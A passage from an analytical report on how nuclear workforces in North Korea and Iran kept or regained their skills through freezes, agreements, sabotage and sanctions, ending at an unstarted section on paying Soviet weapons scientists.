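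The reprocessing staff's achievement is surprising because they had so little production experience. By their own account, they had run the plant only once before the freeze, in 1990, as a test with about 80 used rods, or one per cent of what they processed in 2003. How much plutonium they separated in those years remains in dispute, so they may have had more practice than they admitted. Wolfsthal adds that nobody maintained the plant during the freeze. The staff's main advantage was probably that they had built it themselves between 1986 and 1990 and had brought it into operation. Keeping them on preserved their knowledge of the building and the chemistry, but they must have learned largely in 2003 how to run the plant day and night for months.

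The staff went on learning, and by 2005 they had replaced part of the separation equipment with a more efficient type, which raised daily capacity by about 30 per cent. They told Hecker that they wanted to leave less plutonium in the waste and had not needed the extra speed.

### Reprocessing in 2009

In 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down Yongbyon again in exchange for fuel oil and relief from some sanctions. The deal came out of the Six-Party Talks with South Korea, the United States, China, Japan and Russia. The staff shut down the reactor on 15 July and then began to disable their own equipment under American supervision.

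The government used the pace of their work as a bargaining tool. At the end of 2007, it told Washington that it was cutting the shifts of workers doing the disabling, according to Sigal's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2007*. The crews also slowed the unloading of the reactor to 30 rods a day, and later to 15, though in 1994 they had emptied the whole reactor in 36 days, at more than 200 rods a day.

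| Date | Task | What held it up |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2008 | Stop disabling the plants and put some equipment back | Nothing known, as this was a political decision |
| Late 2008 to early 2009 | Unload the last of the 8,000 rods | The government, which kept the pace slow |
| April 2009 | Refit the reprocessing plant | Equipment: mechanical parts that crews had removed |
| Late April to August 2009 | Reprocess the fuel | Equipment: the plant's daily capacity |

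Hecker's slides, published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2022), show that about 6,000 rods had been removed from the reactor before the American team left. After North Korea launched a rocket on 5 April 2009 and the UN Security Council condemned it, the government abandoned the agreement and expelled the inspectors. On 25 April it announced that reprocessing had begun, and in November it said that it had finished at the end of August. Braun and colleagues date the reprocessing to March in one passage, but inspectors were still at the site then, and their account elsewhere in the report supports the later dates.

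If the announcement was true, the crews needed less than two weeks to get the plant going. One reason is that the disabling had affected only the mechanical parts that move and cut the fuel. The chemical section stayed intact because the plant still held waste that the staff needed to treat. Hecker had judged the disabling easy to reverse. The staff had also run two full campaigns since 2003. At the improved rate of about 480 kilograms a day, 50 tonnes would take 104 days, and late April to the end of August is a little over 120. These dates show no sign that staffing caused a delay.

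### The reactor in 2013

The reactor took much longer to restart. North Korea had blown up its cooling tower in June 2008 as a gesture of goodwill, and the crews had almost no finished fuel left.

| Date | Task | What held it up |
|---|---|---|
| By 2013 | Prepare a new load of 8,000 rods | Fuel, and the equipment to finish it |
| 2011 to 2013 | Build a new water supply from the river | Equipment |
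| 2 April 2013 | Government announces the restart | Unclear: perhaps cooling, perhaps politics |
| August 2013 | First signs of operation in satellite images | Equipment: the pump house |
| 2013 to 2015 | Return to full power | Probably equipment: an unreliable water supply and old machinery |

In 2008 the fuel store held about 1,700 finished rods, less than a quarter of a load, and 12,000 bare ones made for the abandoned larger reactor. The bare rods were slightly too long, but the staff could put metal casings on them and stack nine in a channel instead of ten. The fuel plant had lost its lathes and furnaces during the disabling, and in 2009 workers gutted one of its main buildings for another purpose. Braun and colleagues suspect that crews moved the final steps of fuel production to an older pilot plant beside the reactor.

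The engineers connected the old reactor to a river pump house for cooling, which they were building for a new reactor. Satellite images showed the first trenches in May 2011, and the old reactor showed signs of operating only once the pump house was finished. Braun and colleagues offer cooling as a possible explanation for the four-year gap. The government may instead have had other priorities, and it had moved the old reactor's chief engineer to the new one.

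There is little reason to think the crew had forgotten how to run the reactor. When Hecker mentioned in November 2010 that many in the West believed the reactor no longer worked, the chief engineer smiled and replied that they had said the same in 2003.

### Hecker's forecast of 2008

Hecker visited Yongbyon in February 2008 to judge how serious the disabling was. In *Report of Visit to the Democratic People's Republic of North Korea (DPRK)* (2008), he concluded that the leadership had decided to end plutonium production if the other governments kept their promises, but had kept the means to restart. Kim, in *N. Korea Could Restart Nuclear Reactor Operation*, reports what Hecker told the US Congress. Hecker forecast that if North Korea broke the agreement, it would need 6 to 18 months, depending on how far the disabling had gone, to regain its old rate of six kilograms of plutonium a year,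 roughly enough for one bomb.

North Korea missed even the upper end of the forecast range, whether the count starts when it broke the agreement in April 2009 or with the announcement of April 2013. The reactor did not run until August 2013, 52 months after North Korea broke the agreement. That was within five months of the announcement, but regaining the old production rate took longer. Braun and colleagues think that the fuel in the reactor at the end of 2015 held less than six kilograms of plutonium after more than two years of intermittent operation, which means that the reactor was producing less than half as much as before.

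Hecker estimated how fast the staff could return to full production if the government wanted it, and for several years the government may not have. He also made the estimate before the government demolished the cooling tower, though workers had already stripped out its interior, and before it converted part of the fuel plant. His range was probably too short for the equipment and fuel, and what happened later doesn't show whether he was right about the staff.

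The expected warning time of 6 to 18 months also covered only new production. The fuel unloaded in 2007 and 2008 already contained about eight kilograms of plutonium, more than a year's output at the old rate, and the reprocessing staff separated it in about four months. A government counting on that much warning would have been wrong about the first bomb's worth of plutonium.

### The plan to retrain the workforce

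In 2004 Ri told the American visitors that another freeze or a full shutdown would devastate the workforce, and that everyone, including him, would have to look for new work. In 2008 his staff were taking their own plant apart, and the U.S. Senate report *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program*, on a visit that February, recorded discontent among them. *Hecker shares findings from North Korea trip*, from Stanford's CISAC, reported that North Korea was discussing how to retrain them.

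Ri wanted his people to stay in civilian nuclear energy, ideally by training on a light-water reactor, the standard type of power reactor. In *Redirection of DPRK Nuclear Talent to the LWR Project*, Mulligan and Choi proposed moving about 520 people into such a project. Hecker suggested work at Yongbyon itself in a March 2008 memo, now among the papers of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). Dismantling and cleaning up the site would occupy a large part of the workforce, and Yongbyon badly needed specialists in radiation safety. He also passed on ideas for the research reactor, such as making medical isotopes. Yoon (2008) reported in *Dismantlement Program Applicable to Pyongyang* that South Korea's chief nuclear negotiator, Chun Yung-woo, favoured the American programme that had helped former Soviet weapons scientists into other jobs.

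None of this happened, mainly because of the order of the steps. Hecker's slides place the redirection of workers in the dismantlement stage, after North Korea had disabled its plants and declared its nuclear material. At the end of 2008 the negotiators were still arguing about how to verify the declaration, and the talks collapsed the following spring. Retraining had to wait for a political settlement, although it might have made one easier to keep. There was also no reactor for Ri's preferred option. North Korea had asked for one throughout the talks but made no progress in 2007 or 2008.

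The proposals would also have affected the staff's skills differently. Operators who retrained on a light-water reactor would have remained reactor operators and could have gone back to the old reactor if it was still standing. Clean-up work would have kept the staff busy while removing the plant their skills applied to. Braun and colleagues estimate that a full clean-up would take more than ten years and that Yongbyon's own staff could do it. The idea returned in 2019, when South Korea's unification minister called for a programme on the ex-Soviet model, according to 38 North's *Remediation of Yongbyon* (2019), but that year's talks also ended without a deal.

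### The enrichment plant of 2010 and the site since then

The building that workers had gutted at the fuel plant became an enrichment plant. In November 2010 the North Koreans showed Hecker and his colleagues about 2,000 centrifuges and a modern control room there. Inspectors had been in the building until April 2009, so the crews had fitted it out in no more than 19 months. Braun and colleagues think North Korea could not have developed the machines in that time. They conclude that it had been working on centrifuges for more than a decade and had tested them at another, secret site.

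The same organisation therefore changed from plutonium to uranium, but probably with different people. The centrifuge specialists had trained in Pakistan, worked out of sight and had their own chief engineer. The older workforce could contribute buildings, services and experience in uranium chemistry, but it is unknown how many of them moved to the centrifuge work.

The new reactor shows more clearly what the older staff could pass on. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes the early construction of the country's first light-water reactor, a small one with a target date of 2012 that Hecker thought much too optimistic. Its designers were in their forties and had never designed a reactor. Yongbyon's experienced designers were to mentor them but had only worked on the older type. The IAEA saw the first signs of operation in October 2023, 13 years after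 construction began, whereas Yongbyon's staff had taken under three months to restart a reactor they knew.

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies mainly on satellite images. It reports that the old reactor at Yongbyon stopped in December 2018 and restarted in July 2021, and that crews refuelled it in the autumn of 2024. North Korea must be making fuel again, because its pre-1994 rods ran out with the 2013 load. The reprocessing plant ran for about five months in 2021 and showed signs of another campaign in early 2025. In June 2025 the agency reported a new building at Yongbyon that resembled a suspected enrichment plant near Pyongyang.

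An operator who was 25 when the old reactor first ran in 1986 would have been 60 when it restarted in 2021, so most of the 2021 crew must have been successors to the original operators. Many of them had probably learned the job on the reactor after 2003, from the people who had maintained it through the freeze.

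## Iran: the operators and centrifuge makers kept on through two agreements

At Yongbyon almost everything important was on one site, and the crews' job was to keep it in working order. Iran's enrichment programme is more spread out. Its plants hold thousands of interchangeable centrifuges, and workshops elsewhere in the country make parts for more of them. Iran limited this work under two agreements, from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2019, and most of its specialists seem to have stayed in their jobs both times.

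### Who makes a centrifuge programme run

Rotor makers have the least room for error, because a small flaw in the spinning rotor can wreck the whole machine. Other firms supply motors, magnets and casings. Assemblers put the machines together, test them and reject the bad ones. Cascade operators connect the machines that pass, bring them up to speed and watch them day and night. The chemists who make the uranium gas work at a separate plant in Isfahan. Nobody outside Iran seems to know how many people do each job.

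Iran copied its first centrifuge, the IR-1, from a Pakistani design it got through A. Q. Khan's network. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Iranian engineers assembled and tested these machines between 1997 and 2002 at Kalaye Electric, a company workshop, before moving to Natanz, where Iran was building its main enrichment plant. By 2004 Iran had declared nine sites that made centrifuge parts (IAEA 2004). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006) also mentions military-owned workshops and a private contractor that had worked on a more advanced design in 2002 and 2003.

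That contractor's attempted purchases show that the programme was short of magnets. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that the firm had tried to buy 4,000 magnets, enough for 2,000 machines, and had hinted at much larger orders. Iran told the IAEA that only a limited number had arrived.

Workshops matter more to a restart than any one hall of machines. *On Bombing the Bomb* (Joshua Pollack, Arms Control Wonk, 2010) explains that a reactor is billions of dollars' worth of equipment in one place, while an enrichment plant consists of thousands of small pieces that crews can assemble almost anywhere. If bombs buried Natanz, the workshops would supply another site, and if bombs hit the workshops, Iran could soon set up new ones. Pollack was writing about air strikes, but a freeze has the same weakness, because if an agreement stops one hall and leaves the workshops running, the state can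 restart with more machines than it had before.

David Samuels, a journalist quoted in the Weekly Standard's *Iranian Vulnerability* in March 2015, thought this argument overrated knowledge. A truck driver had worked out the design of the first atomic bombs from old documents. The hard part, in his view, was the industry behind a bomb, and Iran had spent 25 years buying, smuggling and hiring what its own industry could not supply. The evidence on magnets supports him for 2003. But the truck driver had only explicit knowledge, while a rotor maker's knowledge is mostly tacit. Iran's industry also changed after 2003. Grajewski (2025), in *The Most Significant Long-Term Consequence of the U.S. Strikes on Iran*, listed extensive domestic supply chains and "a deep bench of technically trained personnel" among the things that the air strikes of June 2025 had not removed.

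### The suspension of 2003 to 2006

In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, hoping to keep its case away from the UN Security Council. The suspension began on 10 November and lasted 26 months, but some groups of staff had to stop for much longer than others.

| Work | When staff had to stop | Time stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Running centrifuges | November 2003 to January 2006 | 26 months |
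| Making parts and assembling centrifuges | April to June 2004, then November 2004 to January 2006 | About 16 months |
| Converting uranium at Isfahan | November 2004 to August 2005 | Under 9 months |

Some workshops kept working even then. In March 2004 Iran told the IAEA that three private companies would go on making parts because of disputes with the country's Atomic Energy Organisation. At the end of June all the workshops went back to work, and by 10 October assemblers had put together 135 new rotors, bringing the total to 1,274. Albright and Hinderstein (2006) estimated in *Iran's Next Steps* that only about 700 of Iran's centrifuges were fit for use when the workshops stopped again that November. The gaps in the suspension let the makers keep learning.

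The chemists at Isfahan gained the most experience. In November 2003 Iran had promised not to produce feed gas for enrichment, but in May 2004 it told the IAEA that it had never made such a promise. Its engineers finished the plant and began testing it. By mid-October they had put 22.5 tonnes of a 37-tonne batch of uranium concentrate through the first stages. The South African Mail & Guardian reported that they had converted the whole batch before the halt on 22 November, so the last 14.5 tonnes took little more than five weeks.

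Hassan Rouhani, who led the negotiations and later became president, defended this approach in a speech to senior officials, published as *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* (Rouhani 2005). He said Iran needed time because once it had mastered the whole process, other countries would have to accept the fact, as they had with Brazil. Iran's leaders had decided before the European ministers arrived that they would suspend only parts of the programme. According to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, he also said in the speech that the Europeans came to believe Iran had suspended only the activities where it no longer had technical problems. Rouhani acknowledged that Iran had completed the Isfahan plant in the meantime and said it had built some 350 centrifuges since September 2003.

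The number of months those 350 machines took depends on the date of the speech. The Iran Primer's *Rouhani in his own words* places it in mid-2005, but Rouhani ended by sending his listeners to break their fast, which fits Ramadan in the autumn of 2004 better. He was also answering hardliners who accused him of conceding too much, so he had a reason to play up how much work had continued.

Iran announced on 1 August 2005 that it would resume uranium conversion, and crews were feeding uranium into the first part of the plant on 8 August, according to the IAEA (2005). Two days later they removed the seals from the rest. The staff had last run the plant less than nine months before.

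Enrichment took longer. About 30 per cent of the 164 centrifuges in a test cascade at Natanz had crashed or broken when operators shut it down in 2003. Albright and Hinderstein add that crews had disconnected some of the pipes and exposed them to damp air. The operators had run single machines and a group of 19 with uranium, but never this cascade, so in 2006 they were resuming unfinished work. After crews began removing the seals on 10 January, Albright and Hinderstein expected them to need two months or more to prepare the cascade, and six months to a year to show that it worked. The IAEA (2010) dates the first new enrichment tests to February, and in April Iran announced that the whole cascade had produced low-enriched uranium.

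Iran then added centrifuges faster than Albright and Hinderstein had forecast. In their worst case, Iran could have 1,300 to 1,600 centrifuges by late 2006 and would need at least another year to link them into a working plant. In February 2007 IAEA inspectors found two cascades of 164 machines spinning empty in the main plant and two more nearly ready (IAEA 2007). By that November the agency counted almost 3,000 machines there. Iran had started with about 700 good centrifuges and parts for more than a thousand others, so the workshops had perhaps made parts for another thousand since the restart. At the old production rate of 70 to 100 machines a month, that would take about a year.

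The suspension therefore deprived the operators of more than two years of practice but did little harm to the chemists or the rotor makers. Mohammad Saeedi, deputy head of the Atomic Energy Organisation, said on state television in January 2006 that the programme had suffered significantly. AP's *Iran plans to resume nuclear research* (2006) reports that he added that Iran could no longer keep its research scientists in limbo, while CBS News' *Iran To Resume Nuclear Research* reports that he said Iran could no longer keep them from proceeding. Both are paraphrases, and the first suggests a fear of losing the scientists while the second suggests the scientists were impatient. In both, he gave the scientists' situation as a reason to end the freeze.

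Nearly four weeks after crews began removing the seals, Iran ended its voluntary cooperation with the IAEA and asked the agency to remove by mid-February all equipment that ordinary safeguards did not require. Ordinary safeguards cover nuclear material, and centrifuge workshops have none, so the agency lost its regular access to them.

### What the 2015 deal let staff do

By 2015 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, including roughly 1,000 of a faster second-generation type, the IR-2m. That July, Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States and five other powers. The agreement took effect in January 2016 and let Iran keep 5,060 first-generation IR-1s running at Natanz for ten years and 1,044 more at Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain near Qom. Crews stored the rest in a hall at Natanz, where the IAEA monitored them.

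| Staff | Work the deal allowed | Practice it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Operators at Natanz | Enriching uranium in 5,060 IR-1s | Nearly the same as before |
| Operators at Fordow | Spinning a few cascades without uranium | Some |
| Research engineers at Natanz | Testing small numbers of advanced machines | A good deal, on a small scale |
| Rotor makers and assemblers | Very little production | Little |

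The deal banned uranium enrichment and enrichment research at Fordow for 15 years and turned the plant into "a nuclear, physics and technology centre", in the words quoted by Khlopkov (2025), a Russian specialist in nuclear policy. Russian engineers were to help convert two cascades to producing stable isotopes, which are non-radioactive materials used in medicine and industry. According to Khlopkov, staff at the Russian plant in Zelenogorsk have enriched uranium in centrifuges since 1964 and made stable isotopes since 1971. A Fordow operator who learned this work would still have been running centrifuges, much as Ri Hong Sop's operators would have remained reactor operators on a new reactor. It is unknown how many of the Fordow staff stayed on to do it.

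The deal's research terms let engineers at Natanz model new machines on computers and test a few advanced ones, but not build up enriched uranium from the tests, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Comparison Chart* (2015). After eight and a half years they could run up to 30 each of the two newest types, the IR-6 and the IR-8. The work went on throughout the deal. MEMRI, a Washington institute that translates Middle Eastern media, quotes Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of the Atomic Energy Organisation, as saying that the IR-8 had passed all its mechanical tests "with flying colors". MEMRI also translated the April 2019 ceremony at which Rouhani ordered engineers to install a chain of 20 IR-6s.

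The deal restricted the rotor makers most. Iran could replace broken IR-1 centrifuges from the roughly 12,000 in storage, but could not make new ones until that stock fell to 500. The IAEA was to monitor rotor production for 20 years. Even so, managers prepared for the workshops to resume work. In July 2018, two months after the United States left the deal, Salehi announced a factory that he said could make rotors for 60 IR-6s a day. He said Iran had built it during the negotiations but had not started it up.

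Iranian leaders spoke more about plants and research than about jobs. Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, said in June 2015 that research and development had to continue while the limits were in force, and the foreign minister, Javad Zarif, stressed that Iran would not close any facility. Rouhani claimed in a 2017 speech (Iran Watch, *Iranian President Hassan Rouhani's Address during Iran's National Day of Nuclear Technology*) that the industry had completed 42 projects in the past year. Keeping every plant open and research going also keeps specialists employed, but none of these men named that as the purpose, and American negotiators don't seem to have presented it as one either.

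### The argument over permitted research

Ernest Moniz, the physicist and energy secretary who negotiated the technical terms for the United States, argued for the deal in *Negotiator Breaks Down Science of Iran Nuclear Deal*. He said Iran had already reached the threshold of a weapon, and that the deal moved it back for a considerable period and permanently improved inspection. By the estimate in the April 2015 framework, reprinted in The Iran Primer, the time Iran would need to get enough material for one weapon would grow from two or three months to at least a year. Supporters did not think any agreement could remove what Iranian engineers knew. Khamenei had ruled out a halt to research, so the practical choice was between limited research under inspection and unlimited research without it.

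Critics thought the permitted research would undo the other limits. When an interim deal took effect in early 2014, the Washington Free Beacon's *Iran Permitted to Continue Advanced Nuclear Research* reported White House confirmation that work on advanced centrifuges would go on, and stressed that such machines enrich faster. Albright (2014) told the Senate that a deal without tight limits and wider inspection would probably fail or make the threat worse. Congress had wanted Fordow closed. Reuel Marc Gerecht, a fellow at a Washington think tank that opposed the deal, said in the Weekly Standard article that the closer Iran came to perfecting advanced centrifuges, the less a military strike would achieve, because more people would know how to carry on.

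They disagreed mainly about what would happen if the deal ended early. While Iran kept to the limits, a better centrifuge on a test stand enriched almost no uranium. Once Iran dropped them, engineers could build thousands of centrifuges to the same design. The defenders had counted on ten years or more of limits, but Iran began to exceed them after little more than three. Gerecht was right that the research would outlast the restrictions. But closing Fordow would not have removed its operators' skill, and a ban on research would have had to stop several hundred or several thousand engineers from working on something they already understood.

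### The resumption from 2019 to June 2025

Iran left the limits in announced steps, which the IAEA's regular reports confirmed.

| Date | Step | Where the machines came from |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Enrichment above the 3.67 per cent limit at Natanz | Already running |
| September 2019 | More advanced centrifuges in the Natanz pilot plant | Mostly store and research stock |
| November 2019 | Enrichment at Fordow | IR-1s that had stayed in place |
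| November 2020 | First full cascade of IR-2ms in the main hall at Natanz | Store |
| January 2021 | Enrichment to 20 per cent at Fordow | The same IR-1s |
| April 2021 | Enrichment to 60 per cent in the pilot plant | Advanced machines, including new IR-6s |
| November 2022 | Enrichment to 60 per cent at Fordow | New IR-6s |
| 2021 to June 2025 | Thousands more advanced machines at both plants | Mostly new |

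Iran took the early steps within days. On 5 November 2019, in a speech that MEMRI translated, Rouhani announced that operators at Fordow would start feeding gas into the centrifuges the next day, and that Iran could reverse the step. Within the week, the IAEA confirmed that Fordow was enriching uranium for the first time in nearly four years. The Russian company working on stable isotopes there then suspended its project because it could not use cascades in a plant that was handling uranium.

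Salehi said in 2017 that Iran could return to 20 per cent enrichment within five days. A law that parliament passed in December 2020, just after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, required him to do it. Iran informed the IAEA on 31 December, and operators at Fordow began on 4 January. They had last enriched to that level in January 2014. If they had lost know-how at the rate Benkard found at Lockheed, a crew without any practice would have kept about 3 per cent of it after seven years. But the operators had enriched to lower levels for about three of those years and had kept a few cascades spinning without uranium in between. Enriching from 5 to 20 per cent also uses much the same skills as enriching to lower levels.

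The IAEA estimated that Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent by mid-May 2025. In June Israel and then the United States bombed the plants.

### Recovery after sabotage

Three acts of sabotage, which Iran blamed on Israel, hit different parts of the programme, so each gives some idea of how quickly a particular group of staff could recover.

On 2 July 2020 an explosion and fire wrecked the new hall at Natanz for assembling advanced centrifuges. The Atomic Energy Organisation admitted that this would slow production. Salehi said that Iran would build a replacement inside a nearby mountain, but the assemblers resumed work before it was ready. On 10 April 2021, nine months after the fire, Crisis Group recorded that the organisation had launched an assembly line for its new generation of centrifuges and begun testing a still newer type, the IR-9.

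The next day an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and a large number of IR-1s crashed. About half of the older cascades were running again by late May, and nearly all of them by the end of August. Eurasia Review's *Iran* quotes Rouhani, in his last months as president, as saying that Iran could carry out all its nuclear production within one week. The main hall at Natanz took closer to four months to recover. The crews had thousands of stored IR-1s to draw on, so this recovery depended more on operators and spare machines than on workshops. Within a week of the explosion, other operators in the pilot plant had begun enriching to 60 per cent, a higher level than Iran was known to have reached before.

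The attack of 23 June 2021 hit a workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, where machinists made rotors and other parts. In November, diplomats told the *Wall Street Journal* that limited production had resumed by late August and that Karaj had since made parts for at least 170 advanced centrifuges. Early in 2022 Iran moved the work to Isfahan and then to Natanz. The machinists had recovered from an attack and changed buildings twice in about nine months, which is close to what Pollack had predicted.

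### Workshops out of sight

The IAEA could not check the diplomats' figure because Iran had stopped applying the deal's inspection terms on 23 February 2021. Under a temporary arrangement, the agency's cameras stayed in the workshops, but Iran kept the recordings. In June 2022 Iran had the cameras removed. The agency has said since then that it has lost track of how many centrifuges and rotors Iran has made. It could still count the centrifuges in the halls at Natanz and Fordow, but not those that had never been moved into a hall.

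Grajewski therefore counts uninstalled parts among the main resources Iran had for rebuilding after June 2025. Such a stock is hard to estimate from outside. A workforce that could produce 100 machines a month might have installed them all or set aside a fifth, a difference of about a thousand machines over four years. This also makes it hard to judge the staff by the machines they installed, which show only the minimum they made.

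### Stored machines and skilled staff

The steps Iran took up to January 2021 relied on centrifuges it had made before the deal. The IR-1s at Fordow had never left the building, and the first IR-2m cascades came out of storage at Natanz. If the deal had required Iran to destroy the 1,044 machines at Fordow, replacing them at 100 a month would have taken about ten months. Because Iran had kept them, it had them enriching within days of the decision. The machines would have been of little use without skilled operators, and the deal had kept those operators in practice by leaving 5,060 centrifuges running.

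After that the workshops' share grew. Iran had stored about 1,200 IR-2m centrifuges in 2016. By 2025 the main plant at Natanz held more than 3,500, so machinists must have made most of them later, unless Iran had hidden a large stock of parts from inspectors during the deal. The IR-6 is a clearer case, because Iran had about 30 of them in the pilot plant in September 2019 and had installed well over a thousand at Fordow alone by early 2025. Engineers had developed the IR-6 through research that the deal allowed, and rotor makers who had produced very little for three years then made it in large numbers.

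Counting the other types as well, Iran installed at least 5,000 advanced centrifuges beyond those it had stored, or more than 100 a month over the four years to early 2025. That is well short of the 60 a day that Salehi claimed, but his figure was for a factory's capacity, and Iran may never have tried to reach it. The installation rate is somewhat above the 70 to 100 a month that Albright and Hinderstein gave for the IR-1 in the early years, when about half the machines were unusable, even though the later types are harder to make.

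## Sanctions on training, trade and travel, and payments to scientists to change work

Iran made most of its advanced centrifuges under heavy American sanctions. From 2006 to 2016 the UN also tried to keep foreign teaching, parts and money away from Iranian specialists. Elsewhere, mainly in the former Soviet Union, governments paid weapons specialists to do civilian work, an approach called redirection. Either approach could in principle slow a restart by shrinking the workforce a state can call back or letting workers' skills fade.

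### How sanctions could wear down a workforce

A nuclear workforce loses people every year to retirement and better-paid jobs, so it must train replacements to keep its size. If other countries stop teaching its students or sending it teachers, it can train fewer. An embargo on parts affects people who already have the skills, because a machinist without magnets or special steel can't practise. Sanctions on named people can deter recruits, because a young physicist who expects to lose the chance to study abroad, attend conferences or hold a foreign bank account may choose another employer.

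An embargo on parts can do harm within months, once stockpiles run out, while a ban on training has little effect until the people who trained before it begin to retire.

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, in resolution 1737. The resolution called on governments to prevent "specialized teaching or training" of Iranians, on their own territory or by their citizens elsewhere, in subjects that would contribute to enrichment, reprocessing or nuclear-capable missiles. This request was not binding, but the resolution also required governments to stop any training connected with the equipment it banned.

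The Council also froze the assets of 12 people, including the head of the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz and the manager responsible for making centrifuge valves. In 2010 it barred everyone on the list from travelling abroad, with a few exceptions. According to a United Nations press release on resolution 1737, the Council would suspend its measures while Iran halted enrichment and end them if Iran complied fully. Both conditions depended on the government, so a listed engineer could not meet them by resigning.

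The Council went further with North Korea, but it did so later.

| Date | Resolution | What governments had to prevent or stop | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | 1737 (Iran) | Specialised teaching useful to nuclear and missile work | Request |
| June 2009 | 1874 (North Korea) | The same | Request |
| March 2016 | 2270 (North Korea) | The same, with a list of subjects that includes advanced physics, nuclear engineering and computer simulation | Binding |
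| November 2016 | 2321 (North Korea) | Teaching in more branches of engineering and in materials science; most scientific cooperation with state-sponsored researchers, except medical exchanges | Binding |

Governments interpreted the request on Iran differently. Britain began vetting foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects in 2007. The Dutch government closed certain master's courses and nuclear sites to Iranians in 2008, until the courts ruled that this was discrimination, a ruling the Dutch Supreme Court upheld in 2012. That year the US Congress barred visas for Iranians who wanted to study for a nuclear or energy career in Iran. The US government has since put related limits on chip engineers' work abroad.

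The UN measures on Iran lapsed in January 2016, when the nuclear deal took effect, and returned on 27 September 2025. The State Department's *Supporting Snapback of UN Sanctions on Iran with Additional Sanctions* (2025) lists the six restored resolutions. They include 1737, so its request to refuse specialised teaching applies again, as does a list of 43 people that the UN drew up between 2006 and 2012. Russia and China reject the restoration, which matters for the teaching clause because Iran has most often sent its specialists to Russia to train.

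### What happened to training and parts

Nobody seems to have measured how many trainees Iran lost because of the UN request. When the Council adopted resolution 1737, Iran was about to start its first full cascades in the main hall at Natanz. By 2015 it had about 19,000 centrifuges. Sanctions may have kept that number down, but Iran still found enough people to install and run the machines.

There is better evidence that the embargo on parts had an effect. In 2012 a UN panel of experts concluded that sanctions were slowing Iran's purchases of some critical items. Iran was already working on substitutes. In August 2011 its defence minister opened a production line for carbon fibre, which is used in advanced centrifuges and which Iran could not legally buy for its programme. Iranian firms also kept buying abroad through front companies. An embargo that forces a country to make its own materials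 gives its engineers new work to learn from, so it may add to their skill in the long run.

The teaching ban probably came too late. Carrigan uses South Africa to show how countries come to train their own specialists. South Africa posted students to foreign nuclear sites in the 1960s, and five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. Over the same years it built up its own courses, so it relied less and less on foreign ones. Iran had reached a similar stage by 2006. Carrigan notes that Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites as recently as 2003.

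Carrigan adds that Western governments were so worried about Russian scientists leaving that they paid little attention to foreigners coming to Russia to learn. Parrish and Robinson (2000) had already called such study "brain drain through training". They noted that in July 1998 Russia itself closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

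The timing was worse in North Korea's case. The Council made its first request about teaching in June 2009, 17 months before Hecker saw some 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon. North Korea's centrifuge specialists had learned from the Pakistani laboratory long before. A ban might still affect the next generation, but North Koreans now teach them.

Sanctions may also drive skilled people out of a country, which would weaken its programme. Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a recent but imperfect parallel, because fear of repression, as well as sanctions, drove people out. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Scientists in Russia* reports an estimate that as many as 2,500 researchers may have left since 2022, and a claim by a vice-president of the Russian Academy of Sciences that the country had lost about 50,000 scientists in five years. The second figure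 appears to describe a fall in the whole scientific workforce, so it may include retirements and career changes.

Scientists who stayed in Russia became more dependent on the state. Orlova (2026), a Russian science journalist, describes sanctions and severed academic ties as key factors in the growth of state-led science that is more concerned with security. If Iran followed the same course, academic isolation would drive away some of its scientists and lead more of the rest to seek work in government laboratories.

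### The staff of Iran's defence research body

The United States has gone furthest in sanctioning individual scientists. Its main target is the Organisation of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND, from its Persian initials). Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had allegedly led Iran's nuclear weapons programme before it stopped in 2003, founded SPND in 2011. The State Department said SPND had employed as many as 1,500 people, many of them from the old programme, according to The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranians Linked to Nuclear Program*.

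On 22 March 2019 the United States sanctioned 14 people and 17 organisations connected with SPND. Two unnamed officials explained why in a briefing for journalists, transcribed in Iran Watch's *Senior Administration Officials on Iran* (2019). One said that the listed people would struggle to travel, do research at foreign universities, attend conferences or use the international financial system. The official warned young researchers that anyone who associated with SPND would become "radioactive". The other described SPND as a way to "keep the gang together" through projects that maintained weapons skills but also had other uses, and hoped that the sanctions would make it hard to recruit the next generation.

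Two journalists asked how a scientist could get off the list. The first official said only that there was "a very, very high bar", and the second said the message was really for scientists who might join in future. A sanction with no clear way out may discourage recruits, but it gives scientists already on the list little reason to leave SPND. The listing may even keep them there, since few other employers will want them.

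The list also covered only fourteen people, less than 1 per cent of the 1,500 that SPND was said to have employed. Stone (2019) reported in *New U.S. Sanctions Put Spotlight on Iranian Research Institute* that the names seemed to come from documents that Israel had seized in January 2018. Many of those records concerned the programme that stopped in 2003, so the list was probably weighted towards veterans rather than the young staff whom the officials wanted to warn.

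When the State Department listed more SPND staff in October 2025, its descriptions suggested that earlier sanctions had not achieved much. SPND's new director, Reza Mozaffarinia, had been under American sanctions since 2013 for his work for the defence ministry. One SPND group listed in 2019 was still operating and had recently appointed a new head. The department also accused a company of arranging for Iranian nuclear experts to travel to Russia to seek technology and expertise. The company's chairman led a physics department at a Tehran university. These are accusations by the government that imposed the sanctions, but if they are right, SPND could still recruit managers, reach universities and send people abroad.

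The sanctions on SPND had little to do with the operators and rotor makers who took enrichment past the nuclear deal's limits from 2019. American officials described SPND as completely separate from the civil nuclear programme, and the skills of its specialists would matter for turning enriched uranium into a weapon.

### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

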